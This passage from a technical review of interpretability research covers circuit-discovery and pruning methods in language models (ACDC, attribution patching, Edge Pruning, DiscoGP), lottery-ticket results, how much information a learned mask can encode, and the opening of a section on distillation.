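| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The first row weakens the strong claim the most. For example, ablating the circuit for a science examination harms addition almost as much as ablating the addition circuit does. Ablating the addition circuit harms addition far more than ablating random components does, which is the usual evidence that a circuit matters, so researchers who tested only one task would have reported a successful localization.

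Some tasks differed from the averages. Ablating the Boolean logic circuit did little more harm than the random control with either kind of component, and ablating the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged. Li and Subramani also separated the heads and MLP layers that two tasks' circuits shared from those in only one of them. Ablating the shared components did the most damage for every task except addition. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks, so addition seems to have some specialized components.

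In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP layers and three were attention heads. One head mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to whichever tokens matter for the task. These look like general-purpose parts. The two ranking methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them), which is less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

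Han and colleagues' results are compatible with Li and Subramani's. Both studies found that highly ranked neurons are fairly specific. But Han and colleagues ranked neurons by their total score over all of a task's examples, so a neuron can rank highly without mattering in most of them. The models also differ greatly in size. Li and Subramani's had at most 4 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that a larger model might have room for circuits that are both stable and separate.

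Hanna and colleagues compared circuits by their edges and found little separation between those for the form of language and those for its use. They studied five tasks of each kind, such as making a verb agree with its subject (form) and recalling a capital city (use), in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each task's circuit was the smallest set of top-ranked edges that recovered 85 percent of the model's performance. If the models had a language network, the form circuits should have overlapped heavily with each other. Their median overlap was 0.15, compared with 0.11 between form and use circuits.

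However, when Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on other tasks, the circuits for grammatical form did better on other grammatical tasks than on tasks of language use. Two circuits can therefore share few edges and still partly perform each other's tasks. Low overlap is poor evidence that two tasks use different mechanisms, especially since a single task can have several sheaves that share few edges.

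### Groups found without choosing a task first

All of these studies began with a task and looked for its components. Researchers can also group the components first and then examine what each group does. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, pruned three models of the Llama family to estimate which blocks of weights each of many datasets depended on. They linked skills to blocks by labelling the datasets with the cognitive skills they require. They then used a standard algorithm to find communities, which are groups with dense links inside them. Each community of blocks had its own mixture of skills. But when they grouped the skills the same way, the groups didn't match the categories of cognitive science, such as memory or social cognition.

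They then fine-tuned only the blocks associated with a set of skills. This changed the weights more than fine-tuning the same number of random blocks did, but accuracy was not clearly higher, and fine-tuning every block worked best. Random selection can also be hard to beat in pruning. The fine-tuning result counts against the idea that a skill's own blocks are the best place to improve it. It is weaker evidence about where the skill already sits, because a model might learn equally well by adding to other blocks.

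Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, using a method they call ULCMOD. They recorded each neuron's activation on many text samples in three Qwen2.5 models, then sorted the neurons and samples into a chosen number of groups, each pairing a set of neurons with a set of samples. An algorithm moves neurons and samples between groups one at a time to maximize the average activation of each group's neurons on its own samples, multiplied by a score that rewards groups of balanced size. The resulting groups had recognizable topics. With 10 groups, one covered programming, and with 20 it split into narrower groups such as debugging.

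The groups are separate partly because the method's rules assign every neuron to exactly one group. The main test was whether a simple classifier could identify a sample's category from the average activity of each group. In the largest model, with 15 groups, the classifier was right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 79.1 percent when k-means, an ordinary clustering algorithm, formed the groups. A cruder grouping therefore keeps much of the information about topic. The tests also involved no ablation, so they do not show whether neurons that are active on programming text contribute to the model's ability to program.

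### Why training spreads capabilities out

The training loss depends only on the model's outputs, so it doesn't reward keeping a capability in a tidy set of components. In the purely linear parts of a network, internal values can be mixed without changing the loss at all. For example, if a matrix W₁ produces a vector h = W₁x and a second matrix W₂ is applied to h, the result is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix R, replacing W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂R⁻¹ gives the same result, but can thoroughly mix the entries of h. Neurons are somewhat more natural units, because the activation function acts on each one separately and most such mixing would change the output, but the loss still doesn't directly favor giving each neuron a single job.

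Han and colleagues suggest an indirect reason for capabilities to occupy separate parts of a network. A detective story may require logic, physics and insight into motives at once, and these computations would interfere with one another if they used the same neurons. Learning could also suffer, since an update that improves one skill might damage another. They did not test this explanation.

Limited space pushes in the opposite direction, towards superposition, which spreads a feature over several neurons. If two neurons have to represent three features, for example, the network assigns the features directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Reading a feature means projecting the activations onto its direction, which gives 1 when that feature alone is active. Ablating the first neuron by setting it to zero destroys the first feature and reduces the readings of the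 other two to 0.75. Ablating the second leaves the first feature intact and reduces the others to 0.25. Ablating a single neuron therefore cannot remove just one of the second and third features, and a task that needs the second shares both its neurons with tasks that need the third.

Li and Subramani's results in Gemma-2-2B suggest that superposition isn't the only obstacle to finding circuits that are both consistent and specific. If it were, circuits made of features instead of neurons should have both properties. They obtained features using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of many candidate features, only a few of them active at a time. The feature circuits had about a tenth as many units as the neuron circuits and were about as specific, but they were only slightly more consistent. They covered an average of 17.3 percent of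 each example's circuit, compared with 9.4 percent for neurons and at least 91 percent on every task for heads and MLP layers. The autoencoders failed to capture up to 53 percent of the variance in one layer, so better features might change the result.

The size of the parts also affects consistency and specificity. If a researcher treats the entire network as one component, every example of every task uses it, so consistency is perfect and there is no specificity. An MLP layer in a small model is closer to that extreme than a neuron is. Gemma-2-2B has only 26 MLP layers, and a circuit with 10 percent of the model's components can include most of them whatever the task. Circuits made of smaller parts can differ between tasks, but they can also differ between examples of the same task.

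In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left Gemma-2-2B's accuracy at 100 percent. Ablating each example's own top features instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, reducing its probability by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between sentences.

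## Pruning a network down to the part one task needs

Researchers have two ways to search for a small set of components that can perform a task. Greedy methods score the components and remove those that matter least, while learned-mask methods replace each choice to keep or remove a component with an adjustable number and train all the numbers together.

### Greedy removal

The direct way to score a component is to ablate it and measure the damage. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, does this with edges. It needs a set of task prompts and a matching set of corrupted prompts that don't call for the same answer. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces what the edge carries with the value from the corrupted prompt. If G is the full model, H the current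 graph and H′ the same graph without the edge, ACDC removes the edge permanently when

KL(G‖H′) − KL(G‖H) < τ.

A higher threshold τ gives a smaller circuit. In one test task, "greater-than", GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and all 68 belonged to a circuit that other researchers had found by hand.

The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. With τ at 0.001, a thousand removals that each raise the divergence by 0.0009 would all pass, although together they raise it by 0.9. ACDC also tends to miss heads that lower the score of the right answer, because removing one looks like an improvement if the search aims for a high score. Conmy and colleagues recovered these heads only by using KL divergence with a very small threshold. A circuit without them may do the task well, but it is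 an inaccurate picture of how the parent network does the task.

### Estimating the scores

ACDC has to run the model once for every edge. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) avoids this by applying attribution patching to edges, using the same estimate that Han and colleagues used for neurons. The estimate multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient of L, the measure of performance, which assumes that L keeps changing at its initial rate all the way to the corrupted value. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all the edges, and the method keeps those with the largest absolute scores. The same estimate works for single weights. Removing a weight w changes it by −w, so the predicted change in L is −w times the gradient of L with respect to w.

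The estimate is wrong when L doesn't change linearly. Suppose L changes by 2t − t² once the activation has moved a fraction t of the way to its corrupted value. The initial slope is 2, so the method predicts a total change of 2, but the true change is 1. In a small model that completes code documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27 percent of the variance in the true effects and were roughly twice as large as those effects. KL divergence can't serve as L because it is at its minimum when nothing has been removed, so its gradient there is zero and every edge would get a score of zero.

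Even so, the estimates matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues concede that this standard is imperfect, because people make mistakes when finding circuits by hand. The ranking reverses if the standard is how closely the circuit reproduces the parent's output. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) compared both methods with its own learned-mask method on a version of indirect object identification (IOI) with 30 sentence templates. Each method removed about 96.6 percent of the edges in GPT-2 small.

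| Method | KL from parent (200 examples) | Time | KL from parent (100,000 examples) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | – |
| Attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Bhaskar and colleagues put the divergence of a random choice between the two names at 0.69, so both greedy methods did worse than random choice. Fast scores can still narrow the search. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* first uses attribution to select a promising subgraph, then applies Edge Pruning to it. This combined method ran 46 percent faster than the baseline methods with no loss of faithfulness.

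### Learning all the choices together

A greedy method tests each component while holding the others fixed, so it can miss effects that depend on several components together. Learned-mask methods adjust all the components' mask values at once by gradient descent, with the network's weights frozen. Gradient descent changes values in small steps, which is impossible if each mask value must be either 0 or 1. If values in between are allowed, training may leave many components at a value such as 0.3, which removes none of them.

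Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used a compromise called the hard concrete distribution. Each component has an adjustable number θ. At every training step, the method draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes the mask value Z:

S = σ((log(U/(1 − U)) + θ)/β)

Z = min(1, max(0, 1.2·S − 0.1)).

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the results cluster near the ends. The second line stretches this range slightly, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so Z is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. With β at 0.66, a common setting, and θ at 0, Z is exactly 0 in 17 percent of draws, exactly 1 in another 17 percent, and in between in the rest. With θ at 4, it is exactly 1 in 92 percent of draws. When Z falls between 0 and 1, it varies smoothly with θ, so gradient descent can adjust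 θ.

The size penalty is the probability that a mask value is not zero, averaged over all d components:

R = (1/d) Σ σ(θᵢ − β·log(0.1/1.1)).

Training minimizes the task loss plus λR, so λ sets how much accuracy the search will give up for a smaller subnetwork. Cao and colleagues kept λ at zero for the first quarter of training, so that the search found a working subnetwork before it began to shrink it. (Group lasso, another common penalty, needs no masks, because it pushes whole groups of weights towards zero.)

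They tested the method on BERT, an older language model from Google, and trained a new output layer along with each mask. The subnetworks scored 86.9 percent on identifying grammatical relations between words. When they reset BERT's layers to random weights and kept only its word vectors, the score fell to 54.3. The same reset lowered the score for labelling parts of speech only from 93.4 to 87.5, so a high score on that task is weak evidence that the search found an ability in the trained layers.

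### Edge Pruning and DiscoGP

Edge Pruning applies hard concrete masks to edges. If an edge normally carries y, and would carry ỹ on the corrupted prompt, then a mask value z makes it carry

z·y + (1 − z)·ỹ.

Each component now receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store those outputs separately instead of keeping one running total. This takes a lot of memory. The loss is

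KL(parent‖circuit) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²,

where s is the fraction of edges removed so far and t is a target that rises during training. The method increases λ₁ and λ₂ as it goes, to keep up the pressure towards the target. Bhaskar and colleagues found that masks on edges alone had trouble removing enough of them, so they also gave each node a mask that can cut all its outgoing edges at once.

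They also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and 3.87 million edges, using 32 GPUs. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". A circuit of 1,041 edges got 79.3 percent of them right, compared with 82.0 percent for the full model. The circuit has only about 0.03 percent of the model's edges, but the rest of the model still has to run on the corrupted prompt to supply the background values.

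DiscoGP, the algorithm that Yu and colleagues used to find sheaves, masks both weights and edges and replaces whatever it removes with zeros. It keeps every mask value at exactly 0 or 1 with the straight-through trick. Each mask has an adjustable number l. The algorithm adds random noise to l and maps the result to a score s between 0 and 1. The mask is 1 if s is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the backward pass ignores it and uses the gradient of s. If s is 0.7, for example, the component is fully on, but training adjusts l as if the mask were 0.7. This makes the gradient approximate, but the network never trains with components that are partly on.

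The loss has three terms:

L = L_fidelity + λ_c·L_complete + λ_s·L_sparse.

- L_fidelity = −Σ log p_m(ŷ|x), where ŷ is the parent's answer to prompt x and p_m is the probability that the sheaf gives it.
- L_complete = −Σ Σ (1/K) log p_rest(y_k|x), where p_rest comes from the network without the sheaf. It is lowest when that network spreads its probability evenly over the K possible answers.
- L_sparse is the average of σ(l) over the weights plus its average over the edges. Since σ(l) is the probability that a mask is on, each average is the expected fraction kept.

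Yu and colleagues compared the methods on IOI, again in GPT-2 small, with zeros in place of everything removed.

| Method | Accuracy | Weights kept | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 51.6% | 100% | 2.45% |
| Attribution patching | 58.3% | 100% | 3.48% |
| Learned mask on edges | 100% | 100% | 2.97% |
| Learned mask on weights | 98.4% | 1.87% | 100% |
| DiscoGP | 100% | 1.79% | 2.03% |

Chen and colleagues likewise judge that learned masks tend to outperform heuristic searches. The comparison disadvantages ACDC, which selects edges on the assumption that the edges outside the circuit will carry corrupted activations. It also shows a weakness in the completeness test. The network without ACDC's circuit scored 50.6 percent, about chance, but the circuit alone did hardly better. Zeroing a set of edges can therefore destroy an ability that those edges can't produce alone. For DiscoGP, the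 remaining network's failure is even weaker evidence that the circuit is complete, because the training loss directly rewards that failure.

The mask on weights kept 1.87 percent of the weights, but they were scattered across most of the network. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, reported that 93.6 percent of the nodes remained, since a node disappears only when it loses all its weights. With DiscoGP, 17.3 percent of the nodes remained.

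Learned masks can also overfit their training examples. For factual questions, Yu and colleagues used only prompts that GPT-2 small answered correctly. A sheaf trained on capital cities correctly answered 91.1 percent of the training prompts but only 69.2 percent of new ones. It seems to have kept weights for particular facts as well as for recalling capitals in general.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, learned masks for whole blocks, heads and neurons together. On IOI, they removed half the MLP layers and 76 percent of the heads, with 95.8 percent accuracy. They also tested two earlier methods. Edge Pruning removed 43 percent of the heads and no MLP layers. DiscoGP reached 93.1 percent accuracy, but its KL divergence from the parent was 6.69, compared with the 0.02 that Yu and colleagues had reported. The figures probably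 differ because the 0.02 covers only the possible answers, as the 2024 version of Yu's paper specifies, while the 6.69 covers the whole vocabulary, where the pruned network's predictions bear little relation to the parent's.

### Zeros or corrupted activations

Researchers disagree about which replacement value to use. Haider and colleagues repeat the objection that zeros and means put the network in an unnatural state, and add that the search may then find a new way to do the task instead of the one the parent uses. Yu and colleagues argue that substituting activations from corrupted prompts removes too little. On IOI, they found that edge activations were almost the same for normal and corrupted prompts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, so a removed edge might still pass on information about the task.

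The two prompts differ only in a few key words, and the small difference between their activations may contain all the information about which name is right, so that similarity doesn't show that the answer gets through. The background the prompts share certainly gets through. That helps someone studying how the parent picks the name, but a small network that runs by itself would have to compute the background too.

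### From a circuit to a smaller network

Most circuit searches only ablate components, so the model stays the same size, and overwriting activations usually slows it down. García-Carrasco and colleagues report that deleting everything outside a circuit found this way gives disastrous results. Removing edges also saves little, since a component has to stay if any of its edges remain.

They therefore pruned whole heads and MLP layers, and used only zero and mean ablation, which have a direct counterpart in pruning. Their algorithm makes one sweep through GPT-2 small, from the last layer to the first. In each layer it ablates every head in turn and then, optionally, the MLP layer. If an ablation raises the KL divergence from the original model by less than a threshold α, the algorithm deletes the component before trying the next one. The sweep takes at most 156 trials and involves no retraining.

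The three tasks tested were IOI, greater-than and supplying the last letter of a three-letter acronym such as CEO. Each run used a batch of 150 prompts for IOI and 250 for each of the others. The table gives averages over five runs with mean ablation.

| Task | MLP layers removable? | Accuracy | Parameters removed | Hand-found heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | No | 99.9% | 32.9% | 20.0% |
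| Acronyms | Yes | 78.6% | 63.7% | 40.0% |
| IOI | No | 100% | 28.7% | 57.4% |
| IOI | Yes | 96.5% | 72.3% | 35.7% |
| Greater-than | No | 100% | 32.7% | 37.5% |
| Greater-than | Yes | 99.8% | 82.8% | 25.0% |

Zero ablation did much worse. On the acronym task, accuracy collapsed once the algorithm removed more than about 20 percent of the parameters, and repeated runs with the same α gave different results.

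Each head has 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 weights, and each MLP layer has 2 × 768 × 3,072 = 4,718,592. The 144 heads and 12 MLP layers together have about 84.9 million. One network pruned for the acronym task kept all the MLP layers but only 2 heads, which removed 27.9 million weights, or 32.9 percent. A search that spares the MLP layers can remove at most a third of the weights, because the heads make up exactly a third of the total. The smallest greater-than network has about as many weights as three MLP layers and two heads.

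These percentages leave out the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. In GPT-2 small they hold roughly another 39 million parameters, and the pruned network still needs them. Including them lowers the reduction for the greater-than task from 82.8 percent to about 57 percent.

The pruned networks contained only 20 to 57 percent of the heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand. García-Carrasco and colleagues point out that some of those heads contribute very little, and that a head whose output hardly varies on the task can be replaced by its average output. They are more reassured that the networks kept at most 6 percent of the heads outside the hand-found circuits. But that rate is bound to be low when a network keeps so few heads, since two heads chosen at random from 144 would give about 1.4 percent. The overlap with the hand-found circuits is better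 evidence. The pruned networks included 20 percent of the acronym circuit, whereas two random heads would include 1.4 percent of it on average.

As a baseline, García-Carrasco and colleagues trained smaller transformers from scratch to reproduce GPT-2 small's logits. Each student had as many layers as would fit within the size of the corresponding pruned network. The students reached at most 12.5 percent accuracy on acronyms and 2.4 percent on IOI, though students of one size reached 93.2 percent on greater-than. Guessing between the two names in an IOI prompt would give 50 percent accuracy, so the 2.4 percent suggests that an answer counted as correct only if the student ranked it above every other token in the vocabulary. García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the very small number of training examples. The comparison therefore shows that pruning needs much less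 data than training a student from scratch, but not what distillation could achieve with enough data.

The experiments covered one small model, GPT-2 small, and three tasks, each with prompts of a fixed length and a single token to predict. Mean ablation makes this restriction matter more because the averages came from the task's own prompts. Each stored vector can therefore contain whatever those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, and the components that computed this information in GPT-2 small could be removed without any loss of accuracy. On prompts of another form, the stored vectors would be wrong, and the pruned network might fail where GPT-2 small would not.

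## What a working subnetwork does and does not prove

Finding a small subnetwork that performs a task does not prove that the parent network relies on it for that task. There are three separate claims here: that the subnetwork can learn the task if trained, that it already performs the task without that training, and that the parent relies on it for the task. None of them implies the next. For example, experiments on untrained networks have found subnetworks that perform tasks their parents can't.

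### Subnetworks that can learn the task

Researchers could often remove 90 percent of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy, but a network this sparse from the start learned poorly. This puzzle led Frankle and Carbin (2018) to propose, in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone, would match the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

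To find a winning ticket, researchers train the full network, remove the weights with the smallest absolute values, reset the remaining weights to their random values from before training, and train again. Removing a few weights at a time over several rounds produces smaller tickets than removing many at once. In a digit classifier with 266,000 weights, a ticket with 21 percent of the weights reached its lowest validation loss (the loss on examples kept out of training) 38 percent sooner than the full network. A ticket with 3.6 percent of the weights performed as well as the full network.

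A ticket's performance depended on its starting values. When Frankle and Carbin kept a ticket's connections but gave them new random weights, accuracy fell below the full network's once only 21.1 percent of the weights remained. With the original values, this didn't happen until 2.9 percent remained. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues later found that the signs of the starting values matter more than their sizes. Tickets still learned well when every weight in a layer had the same absolute value, provided each kept its original sign.

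Larger networks proved more difficult. Zhou and colleagues mention that the original procedure failed for a deep image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. According to *Pixelated Butterfly* (2021), Frankle and others later found that subnetworks reach full accuracy only if their training is stable against the noise from random batches of examples. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scalability as open issues.

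In *Where to Begin*, Krishnakumar, Sukthanker and colleagues (2025) cut subnetworks out of Pythia language models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. Instead of resetting the weights, they trained the subnetworks further as small general-purpose models. One comparable to the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia needed 9.2 times fewer training tokens than that model to predict text equally well. For models comparable to the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the saving was only a factor of 1.53. The subnetworks also beat randomly initialized models of similar size given the same amount of computation, so the inherited weights helped training. But this general benefit doesn't show that a subnetwork carries any particular ability.

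Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, give a stronger reason not to infer where a capability is located from which weights can be trained to produce it. They trained a random 1 percent of the weights in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and froze the rest, using reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check. Nearly all of the 20 random subsets they tried did at least as well as training every weight, on mathematics problems and on a name-sorting task. Any two subsets overlapped by only about 0.5 percent. Performance stayed close to full training with as few as 0.05 percent of the weights, then dropped sharply at about 0.01 percent.

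The frozen weights were still active in the network, so the randomly chosen weights were not subnetworks that could run alone. Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that this kind of training needs to move the model in only a few directions, about 44 in one of their measurements, and that almost any large enough set of weights can do so. If almost any 1 percent of the weights can learn a task, success with a particular 1 percent is no evidence that the ability is located in those weights.

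### Masks that make untrained networks perform

Zhou and colleagues also left the random weights unchanged and trained only a mask. Without a mask, their untrained digit classifier was right about 10 percent of the time, no better than chance. With a learned mask, it reached 95.3 percent. When they also replaced the weights with positive or negative constants and rescaled them to make up for the missing ones, accuracy rose to 98.0 percent, slightly above the 97.7 percent they got by training the weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories, their best masked network scored 76.5 percent, compared with 78.3 percent for the trained one.

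A digit-recognition network made by masking random, untrained weights can be stored as the mask and a single random seed, because the seed regenerates all the weights. The seed contains nothing about digits, so what the network has learned about them must be in the mask.

*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) reports similar results on ImageNet. Its algorithm, edge-popup, scores each weight and keeps the highest-scoring ones in each layer. It adjusts the scores with the same straight-through trick as DiscoGP. In an untrained Wide ResNet-50, an image classifier with 69 million weights, edge-popup found a subnetwork with 30 percent of the weights that classified 73.3 percent of the photographs correctly. This equals the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34, which is about the same size as the subnetwork. The full Wide ResNet-50 reached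 78.1 percent after training.

The random weights in that run were positive or negative constants; with weights drawn from a normal distribution, accuracy was 67.95 percent. On CIFAR-10, the masks worked best when they kept between 30 and 70 percent of the weights, where there are the most possible subnetworks. Accuracy also rose when Ramanujan and colleagues kept the same number of weights but chose them from a wider random network. Both results suggest that the method works because there are many masks to choose from.

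Testing a module on new examples can show that its mask merely memorized the training data, but it can't rule out that the mask created the ability. Masked networks with random weights also did well on images not used in training.

### Why random weights are enough

The strong lottery ticket hypothesis is the conjecture that large random networks contain subnetworks that perform well without any training. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues first proved it in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), for networks whose neurons output zero when their total input is negative. They showed that for any target network with bounded weights, a sufficiently wide random network with twice the depth very probably contains a subnetwork that closely approximates the target on all inputs up to a given size.

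Their proof looks for a single random weight close to each target weight, which requires an extremely wide random network. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, reduced the width by adding several random weights together. Suppose the target weight is 0.37, and three parallel connections in the random network have weights 0.52, −0.31 and 0.17. The closest single weight, 0.52, is off by 0.15. Keeping all three gives

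0.52 − 0.31 + 0.17 = 0.38,

which is off by only 0.01. If the target weight were 0.21, a mask could drop the 0.17 and match it exactly.

A set of n connections has 2ⁿ subsets, and the sum of each subset is within ε only of targets in an interval of length 2ε. Covering all targets from −1 to 1 takes at least 1/ε subsets, so n must be at least log₂(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, the minimum is 7 connections. Pensia and colleagues used an earlier theorem to show that a constant multiple of log₂(1/ε) is very probably enough. The random network therefore needs to be wider than the target network only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the target network's size and the required precision.

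One experiment rebuilt a trained digit classifier from random numbers. For each of the classifier's 397,000 weights, a solver searched about 21 random numbers for a subset whose sum nearly equaled the weight. The rebuilt network used about 3.7 million random numbers and kept the original's accuracy of 97.19 percent.

A single random network is enough to contain every target network of a given size, whatever the target computes, so finding a digit classifier in it reveals nothing about the random network. Pensia and colleagues also used a counting argument to prove that the random network needs enough weights for its possible masks to distinguish all the targets. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, extended the theorem to attention heads and to transformers without the rescaling step. In GPT-2 models with random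 weights, their masks brought the loss on Wikipedia text close to that of trained models.

However, these theorems don't make such subnetworks easy to find. *Double-Scoring* (2026) points out that the theorems don't specify how many weights to keep in each layer, so finding a subnetwork generally takes a lot of computation and some luck. Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can always find the best one.

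They also found that removing whole neurons is much less powerful than removing individual weights. In a two-layer network, it achieves about as much as training only the last layer on top of random neurons, which can't efficiently imitate even a single neuron. By analogy, a search that can only remove large components of a language model should be less able to create an ability than one that selects individual weights.

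### How much information a mask can hold

Choosing k of n components can encode at most log₂ C(n, k) bits, where C(n, k) is the number of possible choices. The IOI sheaf keeps 1,158 of about 32,500 edges, so the limit is roughly 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes. The table applies the same formula to other published networks.

| Choice | Most it can encode, in bits (author's calculation) |
|---|---|
| 2 of 144 heads, in a network pruned for acronyms | 13 |
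| 68 of about 32,000 edges, in ACDC's greater-than circuit | 700 |
| 1,158 of about 32,500 edges, in a sheaf for IOI | 7,200 |
| 1,041 of 3.87 million edges, in Edge Pruning's circuit from CodeLlama-13B | 13,800 |
| 30 percent of 69 million weights, in the random network of Ramanujan and colleagues | 61 million |

A small percentage of the components can still hold a lot of information. The CodeLlama circuit keeps a far smaller share of the edges than the IOI sheaf, but the choice of edges can encode nearly twice as much information because there were far more to choose from. The smallest hand-built adder in the AdderBoard contest has 10 parameters, which take up 640 bits even at 64 bits each. Its design and position encodings also contain information, but 7,200 bits still seem to leave room for a simple algorithm.

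These are upper limits, because many masks give nearly the same behaviour and a search may use little of the available capacity. The calculation leaves out other information the experimenter supplies, such as the average outputs stored in the acronym network.

The mask is most likely to supply the ability when a search directly rewards correct answers, selects from many small parts and sets everything else to zero. Such a search can assemble a computation that never takes place in the parent. This is much less of a concern for the choice of two heads, because 13 bits can't specify much of an algorithm. The trained weights must have supplied most of that network's ability, perhaps with help from the stored averages.

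One control is to repeat the search for a subnetwork on the same architecture with random weights, as Cao and colleagues did with BERT. Their masks for grammatical relations did far worse on the random weights, so the trained weights contributed a great deal to the subnetwork's performance. But the full BERT might not use those weights the way the subnetwork does.

A second control keeps the trained weights and changes the task. If the mask alone created the capability, a meaningless rule should need about as many parts as a real task of similar complexity. In an experiment on models trained to have few nonzero weights, pruning did find a subnetwork for a meaningless rule, but it needed about three times as many parts as the one for the real task. So the parent seems to contain something suited to the real task, though this might only be separate parts, such as neurons that respond to names,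 that the mask connects in a new way.

Small size is informative for a similar reason. *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) examines how large a random network must be to contain a working subnetwork that keeps only a tiny fraction of the weights. Choosing 100 edges can encode 7,200 bits only if there are more than 10²³ edges to choose from. A very small subnetwork that performs a complex task therefore probably gets most of its ability from the parent's weights, or from the parent's background values if the search leaves those in place.

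### Agreement on familiar inputs

Even when the parent's weights supply the ability, a smaller model may not compute its answers as the parent does. The difference might appear only on inputs unlike those used to build the smaller model. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by simplifying the attention in small transformers. The study didn't prune the networks, but the same problem applies to pruning, because a simplification based on a sample of inputs may keep only what matters for that sample.

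Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences with 20 types of brackets, nested up to 10 deep. To choose the right closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. In the second layer, they reduced the vectors that determine where attention goes to their most important dimensions, as measured on 1,000 training sequences. When they kept only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. But its predictions often differed on new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly.

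The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. Those distinctions hardly mattered on familiar patterns but were needed to generalize to new ones.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. It made the second layer put all its attention on the highest-scoring token instead of spreading some over the others. The simplified model matched the original closely on new patterns, but on sequences with deeper nesting it was slightly more accurate than the original, which got about 75 percent right. A simplified model that matches the original on one kind of unfamiliar input may therefore not match it on another, and it can make the original look better or worse than it is.

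The same problem appeared in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying one attention head at a time changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier. In the most extreme case, simplifying a head that seems to copy earlier names reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 percent in Java and as low as 61 percent in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

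The models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger differences. They also think that including unfamiliar inputs when building the simplification might reduce them in some cases, but not if an important feature is only weakly represented.

A subnetwork that fails on new inputs where the parent succeeds can't fully explain how the parent performs the task. If the two agree on many kinds of input, they are more likely to share a mechanism, but different mechanisms can give the same answers. Chen and colleagues found sheaves that all perform IOI but share few edges, so we can't tell from performance alone which of them, if any, GPT-2 small relies on.

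## What distillation passes from a large model to a small one

Unlike a pruned network, which keeps some of its parent's weights, a student that starts from random weights inherits none from its teacher. What it learns therefore depends on how much information the teacher's outputs contain, which can be much more than the answers themselves.

### The distillation loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual loss. They convert a network's scores z into probabilities using an extra number T, the temperature:

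pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T).

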